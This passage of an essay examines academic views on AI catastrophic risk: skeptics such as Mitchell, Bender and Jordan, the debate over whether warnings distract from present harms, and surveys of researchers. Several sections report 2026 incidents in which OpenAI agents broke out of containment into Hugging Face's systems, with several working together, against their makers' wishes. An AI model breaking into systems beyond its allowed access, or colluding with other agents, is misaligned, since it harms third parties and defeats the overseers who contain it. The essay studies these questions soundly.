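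AI systems have since improved again. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's test, puts the solver in game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize had verified the perfect score. Mitchell and her co-authors could reasonably say in 2023 that AI lacked the flexibility for new puzzles of this kind, but that claim is no longer reasonable.

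A score doesn't show how a model solves the puzzles, though, and the evidence on that remains mixed. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of models that anyone can download. In the best of them, puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity even when the grids looked different. That suggests real abstraction, although the researchers haven't shown that the model uses these patterns to find its answers. The same model solved at least one of ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. It is a small model, far behind Astra, so its unreliability is weak evidence about the leading systems.

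Mitchell's question about method affects the case for catastrophic risk in two ways. A system that relies on accidental patterns may fail when it meets something new, which would make it less able to seize power. It would also be hard to predict, which is a danger because people are giving such systems real work. Mitchell told Riley that she is frustrated by famous people who call AI "devious" and "scheming", and by politicians who make policy on that basis. But in the same interview she praised the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who feared decades ago that people would trust machines too much and hand over control in harmful ways, which could happen without any scheming by the machines. She thinks his worries are still relevant.

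### Bender's octopus and parrots

Bender's argument starts from language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

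Bender and Koller use the story to distinguish form, the words themselves, from meaning, which connects words to what a speaker intends and to things outside language. They conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a year later, applied this argument to commercial language models. A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together based on how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors (including Margaret Mitchell, a different person from Melanie Mitchell) warned about the energy that large models use and about training data too large to document. They argued that such data overrepresents the views of people who already dominate the internet. They also thought readers would see meaning in the generated text and trust it, even though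 nobody takes responsibility for what it says. These dangers don't depend on the system being capable, and some get worse if it is incapable.

Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus has just overheard many more conversations. But developers now also train models on images and on the results of running code, so the premise that models learn from form alone no longer describes the leading systems well.

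The larger problem is that harm depends on what a system does, whether or not it understands. A computer virus understands nothing and can still shut down a hospital. Lack of understanding would protect people only if it kept AI from acting competently in unfamiliar situations. Finding out whether it does requires experiments like Mitchell's rather than a thought experiment about an octopus.

### Boosters and doomers

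In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna turn from language to politics. Their central claim is that AI's boosters and its "doomers" are "two sides of the same coin" (quoted in Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, 2026). They argue that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and, if people handle it well, beneficial. They call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or nonexistent.

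The description fits a company executive who warns of extinction while raising money to build the technology, but it fits Bengio and Russell only in part. They believe that AI can become autonomous and powerful, but Bengio told the UN Security Council that the race is "not a law of nature", and both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. They would have little reason to ask for that if they thought superintelligence was inevitable. Their belief that AI can become powerful also isn't false just because people selling AI share it. Bender and Hanna's argument about evidence is stronger. The 2026 incidents count against the word "nonexistent", at least for agents that act against their makers' wishes, but they fall far short of evidence that AI could cause extinction.

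### Do the warnings distract?

Mitchell and Bender have both argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Bender and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper made this argument within days of the pause letter in 2023. They wrote that the harms of AI are already here and come from the choices of people and companies, and they listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label machine-made content. They also objected that a story about powerful digital minds shifts blame away from the people who build and sell them.

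Mitchell made her case on 22 June 2023 at a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. She and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), by Karl von Wendt, who supported Bengio's side and called himself biased, reports that Mitchell called the threat ungrounded speculation and said it distracted from AI's real, short-term risks. LeCun, by contrast, expected superintelligence to come eventually and thought people would build it to be docile.

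Bengio answered partly by recounting his own change of mind. One of his good points, according to a listener who commented on von Wendt's post, was that people can't prepare for a risk they refuse to acknowledge. Bengio wrote in to correct a number, saying that his "10 to 50%" referred to the chance of superhuman AI, not of catastrophe, and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterward. The organizers declared Mitchell and LeCun the winners, but the voting system had failed and people voted later by email, so the three-point shift may mean nothing. Although 92% had said they might change their minds, few seem to have.

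The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that warnings about catastrophe don't distract the public. The experiments don't settle whether such warnings take lawmakers' time away from immediate harms, which is closer to what Bender and Mitchell now complain about. A legislature that spends a session on superintelligence might well neglect face recognition, but nobody in this dispute has measured whether that happens.

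### Did the models escape?

The newsletter in which Bender and her colleagues quote their book is a reading list for anxious people, published on 17 September 2026 after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into outside systems. In it, they recommend Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Models Don't Go Rogue" because it "dispels the idea" that OpenAI's models "escaped containment".

They are right to be suspicious of the word "escape". People at OpenAI trained the agents, gave them tools, set them a task and built the enclosure that failed, but the word suggests a captive that wanted to get out. If a company's poorly contained software damages someone else's property, the company is responsible. The word may even help the company by making its product sound too powerful to contain, and therefore worth buying. The newsletter notes that after OpenAI announced the "cyber incident", Sam Altman claimed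 that the Singularity, the point at which AI is supposed to move beyond human control, had already arrived.

But deciding who is to blame doesn't explain what the software did. Weak safeguards explain how the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but not why they broke in or why several of them worked together. Engineers who want to prevent the next break-in need to know whether to fix the safeguards, the training or both. Bengio's hypothesis that training rewards whatever achieves a goal at least tries to explain the agents' behavior. It may be wrong, but the incident still happened. He and Bender could still agree on part of the remedy, because the compulsory liability insurance he wants would make companies bear the cost of what their agents do, whatever people call that behavior.

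## Whether academia has a single view

Bengio, Russell, Mitchell and Bender are too few to show what most academics think. Signatures on public letters can't show it either, because they record only the people who agree. Surveys reach people who would never sign a public letter, but most researchers invited to take part don't respond, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

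### The newest evidence

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. That figure would include both someone who wants three more months of testing before each release and someone who wants to shut the projects down. Without the sample, the response rate and the exact wording, it is little more than a sign of the mood in the field.

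*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, well-documented survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started, but the analyzed responses come from only about 4.3% of the people invited. About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so the results mostly reflect academic opinion.

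The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or roughly 125 people, named existential risk. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was about the same in academia and industry.

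O'Donovan and his co-authors go further than their data allow when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The team gave no definition or date, so some of the 51% may have had the distant future in mind. Still, many of these researchers expect something far from normal but worry more about other things. They were also optimistic overall, since 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

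The paper appeared in March 2026, but the team collected its answers in June and July 2024. Tech Brew (2025) noted that this was before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also reported that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favor. The majority reported in November 2026 supported slowing or stopping, which is a stronger demand than not going at full speed. Opinion may have shifted, but the difference could also be entirely due to different people answering a different question.

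Repeated surveys of the same panel give better evidence that opinions are changing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact than the panel had expected nine months earlier. A larger impact isn't necessarily a worse one, but a survey from 2024 is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

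In August and September 2025, Severin Field and his colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when it might happen and what governments should do. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, March 2026) reports that people in academic settings discuss recursive self-improvement less than people at the companies do, and doubt it more. The interviewers chose whom to approach, so the results are weak evidence of how common the worry is among researchers in general.

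Some academics now take recursive self-improvement seriously. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks today's systems are good enough at programming, mathematics and research to make it plausible. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out, but he doesn't predict a disaster.

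### How the question changes the answer

The most often quoted figure is older. In the fall of 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it reached. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%.

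An invented example shows how the mean and median can differ so much. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 70%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the two highest answers raise the mean to about 16%. If those two researchers had not responded, the mean would have been just under 5% and the median 2%. Neither average shows that four of the nine consider extinction very unlikely while two consider it a serious possibility.

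The wording had a large effect even within this one survey. AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the question that didn't specify a cause, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

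Questions about dates had the same problem. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would adopt, so a 69-year gap makes little sense. The 5% is therefore a weak estimate of the actual danger, though it shows that a typical respondent was unwilling to rule out extinction.

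UCL's open question has the opposite weakness, because it gives each person room for only one main worry. Nearly 90% of respondents didn't name malicious use, but that doesn't mean they are unconcerned about criminals and armies using AI. The 3.4% also leaves out some related answers, as 4.0% named alignment and control and 1.0% named human disempowerment. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of respondents, since the team could put one answer into several categories. That is closer to the share worried about catastrophic risk in the wider sense, although some of the answers about control concern everyday decisions.

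The two surveys are compatible because the AI Impacts figure measures how likely researchers think a disaster is, while UCL's measures what is foremost in their minds. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, perhaps because it is already happening.

Surveys that ask other questions give a different picture. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Field published in early 2025, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". That statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't commit respondents to a probability or to changing their own work. Bao and colleagues surveyed AI scientists about both risks and benefits, as O'Donovan and colleagues describe. The largest group, 40.9%, rated both as high.

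| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | The one thing that worries you most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
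| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | How large AI's risks and benefits are | 40.9% rated both high |

A writer could accurately quote the first row to show that researchers fear extinction, or the second row to show the reverse.

### Who takes part

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a former president of the field's main scientific society, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outdo people at every task will eventually exist, which many researchers doubt. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam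 took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it.

Dietterich is right that an answer based on an assumption isn't a forecast. If someone sees a 10% chance of extinction once such machines exist, but only a 50% chance that they ever will, the risk from them is 5%. But the assumption can't account for the whole result, because AI Impacts also asked about extinction without it, and the median was 5% with or without it. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, since people who imagine different disasters aren't estimating the same thing.

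Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth at least one survey to find out whether AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. Her team also checked for response bias and found that most groups took part at similar rates. This suggests that senior researchers, for example, weren't much more likely than others to ignore the invitation. It can't show whether skeptics were, because nobody knows the opinions of people who never answered. If the 85% of people reached who didn't respond all thought extinction impossible, the true median would be zero. That is very unlikely, but the response rates alone can't rule it out, and UCL's lower response rate leaves even more room for error.

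Choosing respondents for their expertise creates a different bias, because people seldom specialize in the risks of AI unless they already think those risks are large. In June 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published the views of 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The specialists judged AI a severe threat to national security and finance, among other sectors. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the group included people from industry, government and the community as well as academics, so its overall results can't represent academic opinion.

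### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Only 21% of the experts in Field's 2025 survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for Russell's point that survival and resources help with almost any goal. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggested that communication about AI safety should start by explaining these concepts.

That would help if people are unconcerned because they haven't encountered the arguments. But the same pattern would appear if worried people were just more likely to read about safety. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried, and reading never changes anyone's mind. If 15 of the worried and 8 of the unworried read the safety literature, then 65% of the readers are worried (15 of 23), compared with 6% of the non-readers (5 of 77).

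A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could do so by surveying a group, giving a random half of it the main arguments and the best objections to them, and surveying everyone again some months later. For now, individual cases suggest that unfamiliarity is at most part of the explanation. Mitchell has debated Russell and Bengio in public and remains unconvinced, so lack of exposure can hardly explain her view. Bengio began to change his mind when he used ChatGPT, so experience with a capable system may lead people both to worry and to read about the risks.

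A person may also know the idea without the name, and so answer no when a survey asks about "instrumental convergence".

### Skeptics beyond Mitchell and Bender

Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician, is a professor at Berkeley, Russell's university, and supervised Bengio's postdoctoral research at MIT in the early 1990s. In October 2026 he called superintelligence science fiction.

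Jordan has long argued that talk of humanlike machines distracts from harder problems in engineering. In a 2018 essay he gave the example of an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots near the fetus's heart, took them as a marker of Down syndrome, and put the risk at one in 20. The follow-up test could kill the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the spots were probably noise that the newer machine had picked up, and that other parents were getting the same bad advice every day.

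It's a good example of a badly designed system doing serious harm without any intelligence. But it gives no reason to think that a more intelligent system would be safe. Jordan's dismissal of superintelligence answers the first of the four questions, whether people can build far more capable AI soon, and has become much harder to defend since 2018. Conitzer describes self-improving AI as an idea that only recently stopped being futuristic. Someone who still calls superintelligence science fiction needs to explain what would prevent it.

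"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, allows for AI becoming very capable. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything because factories had to be rebuilt around it and workers retrained. They expect organizations, laws and safety rules to slow AI's effects in the same way, however quickly laboratories improve the models. They also think a company would have little reason to put an AI system in charge of anything important before it had worked reliably on smaller tasks. In their view, people would keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

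Narayanan and Kapoor answer Russell more directly than Jordan does, because they address whether people could stop a dangerous system. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that the danger arrives with adoption. The agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had decided to trust them, so slow adoption would not have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better isolation and tighter permissions would have stopped the break-in, and that these are the ordinary safeguards they recommend. They and Russell differ mainly on whether such safeguards would hold against a far more capable system.

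The philosopher Dan Williams made a case for a more limited skepticism in November 2026. In general, a person can doubt that AI will wipe out humanity and still support safety research, since even a small chance of such a great loss justifies some spending. Such a person might give AI Impacts an estimate of 1%, tell UCL that jobs are the main worry, and agree with Field's statement about concern.

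### Discipline, funding and closeness to the companies

The surveys provide much evidence on only one of these three, closeness to the companies, and their results appear to conflict. In UCL's data, researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and no more likely to name existential risk. In Field's interviews, people at the leading companies took recursive self-improvement more seriously than academics did. The company employees who signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise warned that progress could outrun people's ability to control the resulting systems.

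Part of the explanation may be that "firms" covers very different employers. UCL invited anyone who had posted an AI paper, which would include someone improving medical scans at a small company, while Field spoke to staff at the few companies building the most advanced models. Timing may also matter, since the interviews took place a year after the UCL survey and the employees' statement came a year after that. If staff at leading companies do expect faster progress, it could be because they see new models before anyone else, or because people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to take the job. Following researchers as they moved between universities and companies would help distinguish these explanations, but no survey has done so.

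Researchers' beliefs about AGI predicted more about their views than their employer did. In UCL's survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Yet those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very capable AI evidently makes some researchers more worried and others keener to move fast.

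The evidence that views differ by discipline is mostly anecdotal. *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported in September that mathematicians had expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reported the same month that security experts thought the incidents so far called for tighter oversight, not panic. Mathematicians may be reacting to how well AI does their own work, while security experts may see a break-in as a familiar problem. But reporters choose whom to quote, and UCL's team, whose sample included social scientists as well as engineers, didn't compare answers by field. Computer scientists plainly don't share one opinion, since Russell, Jordan, Bengio and Narayanan all belong to the field.

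None of these surveys reports opinions by source of funding, so the common suspicion that money explains those opinions remains untested. UCL's team notes that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. That is a good reason to examine its questions closely, but it doesn't show who funds the respondents. A correlation between funding and opinion would be hard to interpret, because funders look for researchers who already agree with them. Bengio began warning about catastrophe three years before his nonprofit received its government funding.
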